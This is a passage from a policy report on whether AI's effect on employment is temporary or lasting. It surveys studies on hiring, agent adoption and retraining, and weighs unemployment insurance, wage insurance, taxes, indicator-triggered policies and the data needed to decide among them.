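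Whether hours recover depends on how much less people choose to work as they become richer, which economists call the income effect. In the version where sales adjust at once, hours are 0.3% above their starting level after 15 years. With no income effect, they are 2.3% above it. If people take more of their gains as free time, hours are still 0.6% below it, although consumption is 5.5% higher. A lasting fall in hours therefore does not always mean that employers want less labour.

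Slow record-keeping can make a temporary loss look deeper and longer. Payroll data leave out founders' own time and most contract work. If new work took one to three years on average to enter the statistics, the 0.23% dip would look like a dip of 0.6% to 1.0%, and the recovery would appear up to five years late. The gap in coverage is large enough to matter. In 2024 the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. However, most of these businesses are part-time, and the counts do not show that AI caused the rise.

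### Installation, turnover and recessions

Early data can also fail to show later losses. After adopting a major technology, firms spend years redesigning work, training staff and adapting software. National accounts miss much of this investment, so they understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it once the investment pays off. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once such investment related to computer hardware and software was counted. The 2018 version found that the effect for AI was small but growing.

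Their paper is about productivity, but the same preparation also requires workers. Suppose the phone company hires 40 people for two years to document its procedures and check the AI system's answers, and leaves 30 support jobs unfilled, so its employment rises by 10. Once the system works, the 40 leave and the company cuts another 150 support jobs, which leaves it with 180 fewer jobs than it had at the start. A study of the first two years would find that AI had created jobs. Some of the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found at heavy AI spenders over a similar period could come from this kind of temporary hiring.

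Firms that want fewer staff often wait for people to leave. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied the adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, at 5,414 multinational firms. All of them already used GitHub to manage their code and were more likely to buy Copilot when their regular contract review came round. The review schedules predated Copilot, so comparing firms with earlier and later reviews helps to separate the tool's effect from the firms' own growth. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring was 29% lower after a year, at about 39 people a quarter instead of 55. Departures and the total number of technical staff did not change.

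The average firm had about 8,000 employees, so hiring can fall this far without visibly changing headcount. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter would shrink such a firm by less than 1% in the first year. If the cut lasted, and a tenth of those extra hires would have left each year anyway, the firm would be about 5% smaller after ten years. Raymond and Dillon describe their result as an initial adjustment and say that hiring could still move in either direction.

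Anthropic interviewed 58 of its US business customers about AI. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers heard of very few US layoffs due to AI, but most of the companies were hiring less. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Most came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed, so their headcount might never fall. Anthropic chose these customers for variety, and they are not a representative sample of employers.

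Employers may put off other job cuts until falling sales in a recession force them to act. Job losses in the Great Recession fell mainly on middle-skill workers, who have also lost the most from automation and trade over the long run. But *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle* (Foote and Ryan, 2015) found that middle-skill jobs had always been more sensitive to the business cycle, partly because volatile industries employ many of these workers. Delayed automation may therefore explain less of the losses than it seems to.

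Managers' plans for AI vary with business conditions. In a survey reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 41.9% of firms with a sustained fall in revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of other firms. Some of the firms with falling revenue may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Nobody has yet seen how firms that rely on AI behave in a deep recession.

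### Cost thresholds

Improvements in AI may have no effect on jobs until they make AI cheaper than the people doing the work. Suppose an hour of customer support costs $12 with a person and $24 with AI, and the cost of AI falls by a third each year. The firm has no reason to change anything for more than a year and a half. Once AI is cheaper, the firm has a reason to hand over all the work it can. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives two such thresholds in AI productivity for a whole sector. Firms use no AI until its productivity reaches the first, and once it passes the second, AI replaces every worker it can substitute for.

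How abruptly employment changes may depend on which firms use AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives two numerical examples. In the first, firms employ people and AI together, and the number of specialists at these firms falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as AI gets better at the tasks. In the second, twelve specialists work at firms that use no AI, while AI agents get better at coordinating with one another. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI-only firms become cheaper, and then specialist employment drops straight to zero.

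Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Real firms differ in wages and costs, so they would cross the threshold at different times and total employment would fall more smoothly. But the second route is a problem for studies that compare employers with and without AI, because both groups could look healthy before the drop, and a competitor with no staff would not appear in payroll data.

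### Hiring freezes ahead of the technology

Firms may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said it had. The respondents may not have been the same people, but the gap suggests that many firms overestimated AI's short-term effect on their workforce.

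A hiring freeze based on expectations about AI can end without any change in the technology. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that large US employers were starting to hire again, having held back partly because they believed AI could take on more of the work. Some executives now said they needed more people because of AI's costs and limitations (Cutter, 2026, *Big Companies Are Starting to Hire Again, Defying Predictions of AI Wipeout*). To the extent that misplaced expectations caused the fall in junior hiring since 2022, that fall overstates what AI will do to those jobs. The people who missed a first job in those years may still suffer lasting harm.

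Expectations of better AI can delay its effects too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to make an irreversible commitment to AI. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable, but it also gives the firm a reason to wait for a better system. A manager could sensibly freeze hiring but postpone reorganising work around AI, because only the freeze is easy to reverse. Early data would then show hiring falling before most of the automation had happened.

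### Chatbots and agents

Even a perfect estimate for one kind of AI may not apply to the next. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect in Denmark, but they studied chatbots in 2024. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, and the Copilot they studied mainly suggested code and answered questions. AI agents need far less human involvement than the tools in either study, so in statistical terms they are a different treatment.

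The use of AI agents has grown quickly. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that offers access to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of AI tokens worldwide. They counted a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling another piece of software, for example to run code. These responses made up 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. Their share of requests is probably smaller, because agent and coding requests use five to six times as many tokens as others.

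Borri and colleagues then identified listed US companies whose share prices tended to move with growth in agent use. Companies with one standard deviation more of this exposure had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. Exposure to AI use in general predicted no significant change once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents. This suggests that studies that treat all AI use alike may average a weak effect with a stronger one.

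The evidence that the effect of agents grows with time is weaker. When Borri and colleagues looked only at what followed the release of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, growth in job advertisements was 4.7% lower after six months and 4.3% lower after nine. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, since investors may have marked some companies down for reasons that also made those companies hire less. Companies may also advertise fewer jobs without employing fewer people.

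### Models of the transition

If past data cannot settle the long-run effect, a model can show which assumptions that effect depends on. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) simulates workers from age 25 to 64. Each year, the workers choose an occupation by weighing its pay against what they would learn in it. In the model, AI can speed up a task, take it over or lower the skill it requires. Althoff and Reichardt used a long-running survey of Americans' careers to estimate how skills affect pay, and had language models rate what AI could do to each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

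In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%. The ratio of high wages (the 90th percentile) to low wages (the 10th) falls by 24%, compared with 13% under slow progress and 33% under rapid progress. Inequality falls mainly because AI lets less skilled workers do jobs that used to be closed to them. People also learn less when their tasks are easier, which takes about 3 percentage points off the average wage gain.

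The result also depends on other inputs, including a 27% cost saving from automating a task, taken from Acemoglu, and a cost of changing occupation equivalent to a 29% wage cut. The cost of adopting AI matters most for average wages. Althoff and Reichardt inferred it from who used generative AI at work in 2024, and put it at about a quarter of a worker's output. Including it reduces the average wage gain from 28% to 0.3%. They regard the lower figure as conservative because adoption costs should fall. The long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on whether a cost estimated from AI's second year of wide use will persist.

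The model cannot show what happens to total employment because it has no unemployment and the average change in employment is zero by construction. Some occupations lose more than half their workers, but everyone who leaves one moves straight into another. In the simulated transition, current workers gain the equivalent of 15% to 45% of lifetime wages, with the widest differences among older workers. Those gains would be smaller if workers went months without pay between jobs.

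Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, does allow people to leave the labour force. Displaced workers need retraining, and the system can handle only so many at once:

people retrained per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here U is the number of people in the retraining system, Z is the most people it can retrain in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people finish without crowding. Suppose retraining takes a year on average without crowding and the system can retrain at most 100,000 people a year. With 20,000 people in the system, retraining takes an average of about 13 months. If the number stays at 300,000, the average is more than three years. A longer wait makes disability benefits or early retirement more attractive, and some people stop trying to return to work.

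Levy Yeyati keeps the final amount of automation fixed and changes only its speed. When adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26% when it takes 4.4 years. If AI displaced 30% of all workers, 2.4% of the workforce would leave permanently under the slower adoption and 7.8% under the faster.

Levy Yeyati set up the model using data on past displaced workers, which is where the 8% comes from, so only the 26% is a prediction. The model also assumes that nobody expands retraining when the queue grows. Still, it shows how a temporary shock can cause a permanent loss. It also gives a reason not to be too reassured by small early effects, because displacement in the model starts slowly and peaks when adoption is half complete.

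### What would distinguish a delay from a lasting fall

A fall in employment over the next few years would not by itself show which kind it was. Several other patterns would help.

| What to watch | Suggests a delay | Suggests a lasting fall |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at new firms in exposed industries | They grow faster than in other industries | They do not, even if more firms start up |
| New graduates in exposed occupations | Each year's intake does better than the last | Each intake does as badly or worse |
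| Firms that froze hiring | They hire again while using more AI | They cut further as AI improves |
| Exposed jobs after a recession | They return when sales do | Sales recover without them |
| Paid hours and real wages | Hours recover | Both stay below their earlier path |

The first pattern may already be starting. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10% to 20% more in industries where AI is most useful to founders. Jobs at new establishments have not yet grown faster in industries more exposed to AI. These firms may need more time, or they may be able to grow without employees. The long-term effect also depends on how many jobs new firms keep after hiring. In the computing era, each year's new firms together still had about 80% of their initial employment after five years.

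Studies of young workers need to follow the same people over time as well as track age groups. If firms hire 2030 graduates normally but 2024 graduates are still behind, demand has recovered and the lasting harm is to the earlier graduates' careers. If both groups are behind, the problem is more likely to be weak demand.

Esposito and Zhang propose the net reinstatement ratio, which divides the paid hours in new activities by the hours that automation has displaced since a base year. A ratio that climbed towards 1 would suggest that replacement work was only delayed, while a ratio that stalled well below 1 would suggest a lasting loss. But displaced hours are hard to count. When Esposito and Zhang calculated a rough equivalent for 1990 to 2018, they got 1.09 with one way of counting losses and 2.92 with another.

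Early signs of recovery would not be enough to show that a fall in employment is temporary. In Fofanah's simulation, human employment dropped when AI entered the market, regained about half the loss and then stayed below the path it would have followed without AI. Halfway through that recovery, the loss would have looked temporary. A recovery that continued after AI had stopped spreading and improving would be stronger evidence, but AI may not stop for long enough. In Esposito and Zhang's gradual case, hours worked take about seven years to recover from one improvement, whereas AI agents went from a small share of OpenRouter's traffic to most of it within a year. If each new generation of AI reduces employment before it has recovered from the last, employment could stay below its old path for decades even if each loss is temporary.

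## Which unknowns would change a policy decision

A question about AI and employment matters to a policy decision only if some possible answer would change the government's choice. The government can act without settling the others. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before making a choice. It is zero if the government would choose the same policy whatever it learned.

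### What an answer is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that AI causes a temporary dip in employment and a 30% chance that it causes a lasting fall. It can afford only one of three policies. Transition support (retraining and a few years of help) works very well if jobs come back and badly if they don't. Permanent income support does the opposite, and better unemployment insurance does fairly well in both cases. The scores below, out of 10, are illustrative.

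| Policy | Temporary dip (70%) | Lasting fall (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition support | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Permanent income support | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Better unemployment insurance | 8 | 7 | 7.7 |

With no further information, the government should improve unemployment insurance. If it could learn the outcome first, it would choose transition support for a dip and permanent income support for a lasting fall, for an expected score of

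0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7

The information is therefore worth at most 9.7 − 7.7 = 2.0.

Real studies are less reliable than that. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about 0.8. If it pointed to a temporary dip, the government would switch to transition support. If it pointed to a lasting fall, the probability of a lasting fall would rise from 30% to 63%, but the government would still choose better unemployment insurance, which scores highest whenever that probability is between 29% and 67%. A drop from 30% to 25% would be enough to change the policy.

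### The cost of waiting

Information also loses value if it arrives late. Suppose each policy's benefits are spread evenly over 20 years and the answer comes after five years. A government that did nothing until then would get three quarters of 9.7, or about 7.3, which is less than the 7.7 it would get by improving unemployment insurance now and never learning the answer. If it improved unemployment insurance now and switched when the answer came, it would get 9.2.

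The 9.2 figure applies only if a government can switch policies without loss. But people plan their lives around a permanent benefit, and voters defend it. A government that started with permanent income support and could never withdraw it would have an expected score of 5.5.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) accept that waiting would let a government aim its policies at the problems that appear, but they object that data, analysis and legislation take time. When many American manufacturing workers lost their jobs to competition from China, much of the policy debate came after the damage was entrenched. If most of the income from AI goes to a small group of owners, waiting could also give that group time to become powerful enough to block reform. They therefore suggest starting some policies on a small scale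 so that a government can expand them quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly recommends pilots of wage insurance and applied training, along with better data.

A few policies only work if they start early. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes giving Americans investment accounts before any large loss of jobs. At 5% a year, $1,000 invested now grows to about $2,650 in 20 years, but only to about $1,630 by then if the government starts ten years later. The framework also warns that some early measures could backfire. Tying income more closely to having a job may help in a temporary shock but become an obstacle if many people later have to live without a job.

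### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance pays people for a limited time while they look for work, so its usefulness depends on how long the search takes. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours strengthening it because it is flexible and automatic, which suits a shock of unknown size. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies. The two positions are compatible. Benefits lasting 26 weeks cover the gap if most people find work within six months, but they run out a quarter of the way through a two-year search.

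Anthropic cites research from the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. Employers resumed hiring after both, so this evidence is less useful for judging benefits during a lasting fall in hiring. Unemployment insurance does little for graduates who have never had a job, because eligibility depends on past work. This is a serious limitation, since the clearest change so far is a fall in the hiring of young people. Anthropic suggests separate payments for new entrants who have searched for some time without finding work, but only once unemployment reaches about 10%.

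Wage insurance helps people who find a new job at lower pay. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studies a US scheme for workers who lost their jobs because of international trade. The scheme paid up to half the difference between old and new wages for up to two years, so someone who went from $30 an hour to $20 could receive $5 an hour. Only people aged 50 or over qualified, so the researchers compared workers just above and just below that age. They also used rejected applicants to check for effects of other benefits that start at 50.

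According to a summary from the NBER, a US research organisation, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. After four years they were equally likely to have a job, but they had earned over $18,000 (26%) more in total, mainly because they had spent about four fewer months out of work. The researchers estimate that savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue more than covered the cost. Anthropic notes that evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging.

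This is strong evidence for similar workers in a similar labour market. The case for extending wage insurance to people displaced by AI depends mainly on whether there are jobs for them to take. The scheme paid nothing to people who stayed out of work, and it could not have shortened their search if nobody was hiring. The missing intercept is a problem here too. If a 51-year-old takes a vacancy sooner because of the scheme, a 49-year-old may have to search longer, and both changes would count as benefits in the comparison. A national scheme might therefore raise employment by less than the study suggests. Two years of payments would also replace only about 5% of the loss for someone whose pay stayed $10 an hour lower for 20 years.

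Neither kind of insurance requires proof that AI caused a particular layoff. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason. Dynan and colleagues doubt that officials could reliably tell which job losses are due to AI. They suggest that a government that wants to limit the cost could use visible signs of structural change, such as a mass layoff or shrinking employment in an occupation.

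### Retraining

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, is the largest recent study of retraining, and its results are fairly encouraging for workers exposed to AI. It compared people in 1.9 million spells of government-funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. For workers from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations.

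The study was not a randomised trial, so part of the gain may reflect differences between people who choose to train and people who don't. Dynan and colleagues describe the wider record of training programmes as mixed. The programmes with the best results choose applicants carefully, teach skills for industries that are hiring locally, and support participants throughout. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used Virginia records and found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings for workers displaced by trade. If that result held for AI, a government might choose between them on cost.

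Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how much it raises earnings and how long the new skill stays valuable. If a course costs $10,000 and the new job lasts two years, raising earnings by $3,000 a quarter returns $24,000, but raising them by $1,000 a quarter returns only $8,000. Dynan and colleagues report that an earlier US programme raised earnings for most of a decade before the gain faded, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. Faster progress in AI could make such gains fade sooner.

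Retraining capacity also matters. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* reports that the first large federal programme retrained 1.9 million people in the decade after it began in 1962. If AI displaced 3% of roughly 160 million US workers within a few years, nearly five million people might need help. A course that works for 10,000 people could also work less well if five million took it and applied for the same vacancies.

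Working in an occupation that is highly exposed to AI is a poor reason to give someone a place on a training course. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) rates 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job, and finds that workers in many of the most exposed occupations are relatively well equipped to change jobs. A programme that selected people by exposure alone could spend much of its budget on software engineers who would have found work anyway. To avoid this, officials need to know which displaced workers are struggling.

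### Support for junior hiring

Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, says that juniors' routine work subsidised their training, and that AI has now cut this subsidy. Firms train too few people when rivals can hire them away, so Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could encourage or pay employers to coordinate their junior hiring.

The cost of a subsidy per additional trainee depends on how many juniors firms would have hired without it. In the law firm example, training one junior left the firm $40,000 short, so a $40,000 subsidy would make the job viable. If half of the subsidised juniors would have been hired anyway, each additional trainee costs the government $80,000. If nine in ten would have been, each costs $400,000. At the assumed pay gain of $40,000 a year, a trainee would take two years to earn back $80,000 and ten years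 to earn back $400,000.

The case for a subsidy also depends on whether experienced lawyers will still be in demand in ten years. A subsidy prevents a shortage if AI is taking over only the work that used to train them, but if AI goes on to do the senior work too, the subsidy trains people for jobs that will disappear. Waiting for certainty harms those who miss out on training in the meantime, because an employer may prefer a new graduate to someone who has spent five years in an unrelated job. Governments could limit the risk of acting early by subsidising training that is useful in several occupations.

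Anthropic proposes a related measure, tax credits for firms that move existing staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. These credits could prevent layoffs, but they could also keep unproductive firms in business, and they would not help people who were never hired.

### Taxes on labour and capital

Governments can make it cheaper to employ people. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing US payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%. How many jobs this would save depends on how fast the cost of AI is falling. If it falls by a third each year, the cut delays the point at which AI becomes cheaper than a person by about five months. If it falls by 5% a year, the delay is more than three years. Payroll taxes fund pensions and health care for older people, so the government would have to find that money elsewhere.

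The need for new taxes on capital depends on who receives the income from AI. Dynan and colleagues model an economy in which AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Federal debt ends up below the official projection by 49% of GDP. If that fifth received the extra income as a mixture of wages and profits, debt would be below the projection by 94% of GDP. Output is the same in both cases. Debt differs because they assume a tax rate of 15% on the capital income and about 26% on the mixture.

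Higher taxes on capital would discourage some investment, and owners could move part of their capital abroad. The better choice also varies by country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) contrasts the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, with the United Kingdom, which would pay many of its licence fees to foreign suppliers. The American government can tax the suppliers' profits at home and decide how to share them, while the British government first has to find a tax that reaches those profits. It therefore matters more to the British government than to the American one to know how much of what its firms save on labour goes abroad in fees.

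The case for a special tax on AI use would depend more heavily on causal evidence. If the aim is to slow displacement, the government needs to know whether AI is displacing workers and whether the tax would change what firms do. Critics object that the tax would mostly push customers towards foreign models.

### Income for people without work

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, according to Dynan and colleagues, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. In their most severe scenario, about 6% fewer people have jobs after 30 years. Paying the same amount only to the people who would otherwise have had jobs, around ten million at today's employment, would cost about $150 billion a year. But officials would have to distinguish people who could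 not find work from those who did not want it, and recipients would lose the payment if they took a job. The case for paying everyone becomes stronger as more people are out of work and as it becomes harder to tell these two groups apart.

A basic income's effect on people's willingness to work also matters less if the fall in employment is lasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey in which economists expected a basic income to lower labour-force participation by two percentage points. That would be a problem if employers were short of staff, but Dynan and colleagues point out that policymakers might not mind it much if there were permanently too few jobs.

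The survey included 69 economists and 401 members of the public and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Retraining was the most popular of six policies among economists, with 71.8% in favour. They expected it to raise participation by one percentage point if AI progressed rapidly, although no study of retraining has covered such conditions. Among economists, 37.4% supported a basic income, compared with 47.9% of the public. The two groups differed most over guaranteeing everyone a government-funded job, which 13.7% of economists and 57.1% of the public supported. More research on the effects of a job guarantee might narrow that gap, but some of it probably comes from disagreement about how much work matters apart from the income.

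### Policies triggered by an indicator

A government that cannot predict the outcome could pass a law now and have it take effect only if conditions worsen. Anthropic's framework works roughly like this, with unemployment as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | Main responses in Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have exhausted them |
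| Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement, possibly new taxes and a basic income |

A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 also relies on the unemployment rate. It would allow 52 weeks of benefits once the rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes several other bills before Congress, many of which would pay for training.

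Automatic triggers avoid delays while politicians argue and let people know in advance what help they would get. The United States has had such a trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970, but Anthropic notes that it can take effect late and unevenly across states, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

More seriously, the unemployment rate leaves out people who are not looking for work. If 595 of 1,000 adults have jobs and 25 are looking for one, unemployment is 4% and participation is 62%. If 30 of those jobs then disappear and the people who held them don't look for new ones, unemployment rises only to 4.2%, while participation falls to 59%.

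| What the 30 people do | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All look for work | 8.9% | 62% |
| 10 look for work, 20 do not | 5.8% | 60% |
| None looks for work | 4.2% | 59% |

The loss of jobs is identical, but only the first case would trigger the longer benefits in Wyden's bill.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material rise in US unemployment due to AI. Irwin and Brown suggest that the effect may be appearing as slower hiring instead. In Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, unemployment rises by only two percentage points while participation falls by four. From today's 4%, that would take unemployment to 6%, too low to meet Wyden's trigger or Anthropic's 10% level, even though the scenario describes major and permanent displacement.

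Anthropic advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but its framework sets no threshold for acting on a change in any of them. The framework also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for labour, although the unemployment rate alone does not show which is occurring.

Policymakers could also mistake unemployment with other causes for an effect of AI. US unemployment passed 8.5% in 2009 and again in 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI. Extending unemployment benefits was still sensible, because people needed the money whatever the cause, but introducing a permanent basic income in response to the same rise in unemployment could have been an expensive mistake.

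A better design would match the trigger to the policy. High unemployment is a reasonable trigger for longer benefits, but the share of recent graduates in work would be more useful for help with first jobs. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job would be a better guide to a general lack of work than overall participation, which falls as a population ages. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start buying company shares for the public if capital's share of income passed a set level. Permanent changes should require several indicators to stay bad for years, and probably a fresh vote in the legislature.

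### Which gaps to close first

Two official reviews list what researchers still need to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies gaps in data linking AI adoption to employment, and in evidence on new jobs and changing careers and on which protections help workers. The UK government's review lists as unknown whether AI is causing changes in jobs and pay, who is most at risk, how many new jobs are appearing, how quickly workers can move into them, and how the tasks within jobs are changing.

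The lists overlap on new jobs and on the link between adoption and employment. Only the international report includes the effectiveness of worker protections, and only the British one includes the speed of transitions. Neither list asks whether a fall in demand for work would last, though that could decide between temporary and permanent support. The reviews also don't rank their gaps. A ranking for policy should consider what each answer could change, whether it could arrive in time, and how costly a mistake would be. On the evidence so far, a reasonable order is:

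| Unknown | Decision it could change | Chance of an answer within five years | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which support works for people AI displaces | Wage insurance, retraining or something else | Good | Moderate |
| 2. Whether people who miss a first job catch up | Support for junior hiring | Fair | High for those affected |
| 3. Who receives the income from AI | Which taxes to raise | Fair | High, and grows with delay |
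| 4. Whether demand for work falls for good | Temporary or permanent income support | Poor | Very high |
| 5. AI's effect on total employment | How much support to fund | Poor | High |
| 6. How much of the fall in junior hiring AI caused | Taxes or limits on AI use | Fair | Low for general support |
| 7. Which occupations are most exposed | Whom to target | Good | Low if everyone qualifies |

Whether AI will cause a lasting fall in employment is the question with the largest consequences, but it is not the best one to study first because the answer may not arrive in time to guide policy. If an answer would be worth 2.0 and has a 10% chance of arriving in time, its expected value is 0.2, while an answer worth 0.8 with a 75% chance has an expected value of 0.6. A government can find out within a few years whether wage insurance helps former support staff, whereas the lasting effect on employment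 may take decades to appear. In the meantime, it should favour policies that do reasonably well whether or not there is a lasting fall.

The cause of the fall in junior hiring ranks low for a similar reason. A 23-year-old who can't find a job needs help whether the cause is AI, remote work or high interest rates. Economists argue about this question most, and the answer would matter a great deal to a government considering a tax on AI or limits on how fast firms could adopt it. It would also help predict whether the problem will fade, which is why the question ranks above exposure scores.

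The order depends on people's values. Suppose someone gives permanent income support a score of 9 even if the dip is temporary, because they welcome the freedom to work less. They would choose it now, and learning the outcome first would be worth only 0.7 to them, compared with 2.0 in the original example. Few Americans seem to hold that view. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 people in which 67% thought a future without traditional jobs for most people would be mostly bad. Someone who cares mainly about total income would also give less weight to whether particular graduates catch up.

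The most important unknown also differs by country. Britain has more reason than the United States to prioritise the question of where AI profits go. American results on wage insurance may not hold in Germany. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection. In a country with no reliable way to pay people who lose their jobs, the most urgent unknown may be how quickly the government could build one.

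## Data and studies that would narrow the uncertainty

Governments could find out within a few years which kinds of support help people displaced by AI, and whether young people who miss a first job catch up. But most of the data they need is scattered or doesn't exist yet. AI companies have data on how people use their systems and tax offices have data on who is paid, but neither can tell whether people who use AI later lose their jobs. The Danish survey that linked the two kinds of data covered only chatbots and 11 occupations.

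The designs below would fill different gaps. The timings are rough estimates.

| What to collect | Question it would answer | First useful results | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of AI use, linked to pay records | Whether employment, pay or hiring changes where people use AI more | 1–2 years | Effects common to users and non-users |
| Results of offering AI at random to firms and towns | Whether AI causes those changes, and what happens to local competitors | 2–4 years | Nationwide and very slow effects |
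| Prices, sales and labour per unit, by service | Whether cheaper output brings work back | 2–3 years | Demand once prices have fallen much further |
| New firms, tasks and job titles | Whether new work is appearing | Months | Whether it lasts and adds jobs |
| Careers of people who started work since 2022 | Whether a bad start does lasting harm | 1–2 years for early careers, the 2040s for mid-career | How later entrants will fare |

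### Linking AI use to pay records

A statistical office could ask a large sample of workers each quarter how many hours they used AI and for which tasks, then link the answers to their occupation, pay and hours in payroll and tax records. Employers would report separately on the work that AI systems do unattended. If a phone company's system handles 10,000 contacts a week, and each would have taken an employee six minutes, it does 1,000 hours of work a week, or the work of about 25 full-time employees. That doesn't mean 25 jobs have gone, because some customers would never have called if they had to wait for a person. The linked payroll records would show what happened to the support staff.

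In the United States, wage records generally lack the worker's occupation. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank urged lawmakers at a July 2026 Senate hearing to add occupations to these records and to link firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages. Britain already has part of such a system. The Office for National Statistics' *New insights on labour market dynamics from UK Linked Employer-Employee Data (LEED)* (2026) combines payroll and business records to measure hires, departures and moves between jobs, though these statistics are still in development. Adding firms' answers about AI would be much cheaper than creating a new survey.

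No single measure of AI use is good enough, so *Position* recommends combining several imperfect ones and checking them against each other. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) suggests counting tokens, users or conversations, or using records of business spending. Disagreements between measures can be informative. If a firm's token count triples while its staff report no change in their use of AI, agents are probably doing more of the work.

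Records this detailed could expose the medical details and trade secrets in conversations with AI, and employers could use logs of individual use to judge staff. Researchers don't need the conversations, so an AI company could send the statistical office only weekly totals for each business customer. The office could then match the totals to employers' tax numbers, remove names and let approved researchers analyse the file in a secure setting. The law would also have to bar employers and tax inspectors from using the file, or people would have good reason to give false answers. The weekly totals would leave out employees who use personal accounts, so the office would still need the worker survey.

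### Who controls the usage data

The UK government has started to negotiate access to data. In June 2026 it set up the AI Economics Institute, which absorbed the AI and Future of Work Unit. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute inherits a data partnership with LinkedIn and will explore with the tax authority and the statistics office which records researchers could use. More than 30 large companies, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to share data on AI in their workplaces, according to the government's *Government to partner with tech companies trade unions and industry leaders*.

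Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a joint statement with the UK government that commits them to sharing insights about AI use, partly by building on what they already publish, but not to providing usage records. *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the government's prospectus for the institute, lists access to such records as something to explore.

AI companies have an interest in what research on AI and jobs finds, because evidence that AI replaces labour helps them sell it and evidence that few people lose their jobs helps them avoid regulation. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study published by Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) released scores for how much of each occupation's work people already do with the company's model, Claude. Other researchers can test those scores against employment data, but they cannot check the conversations the scores are based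 on.

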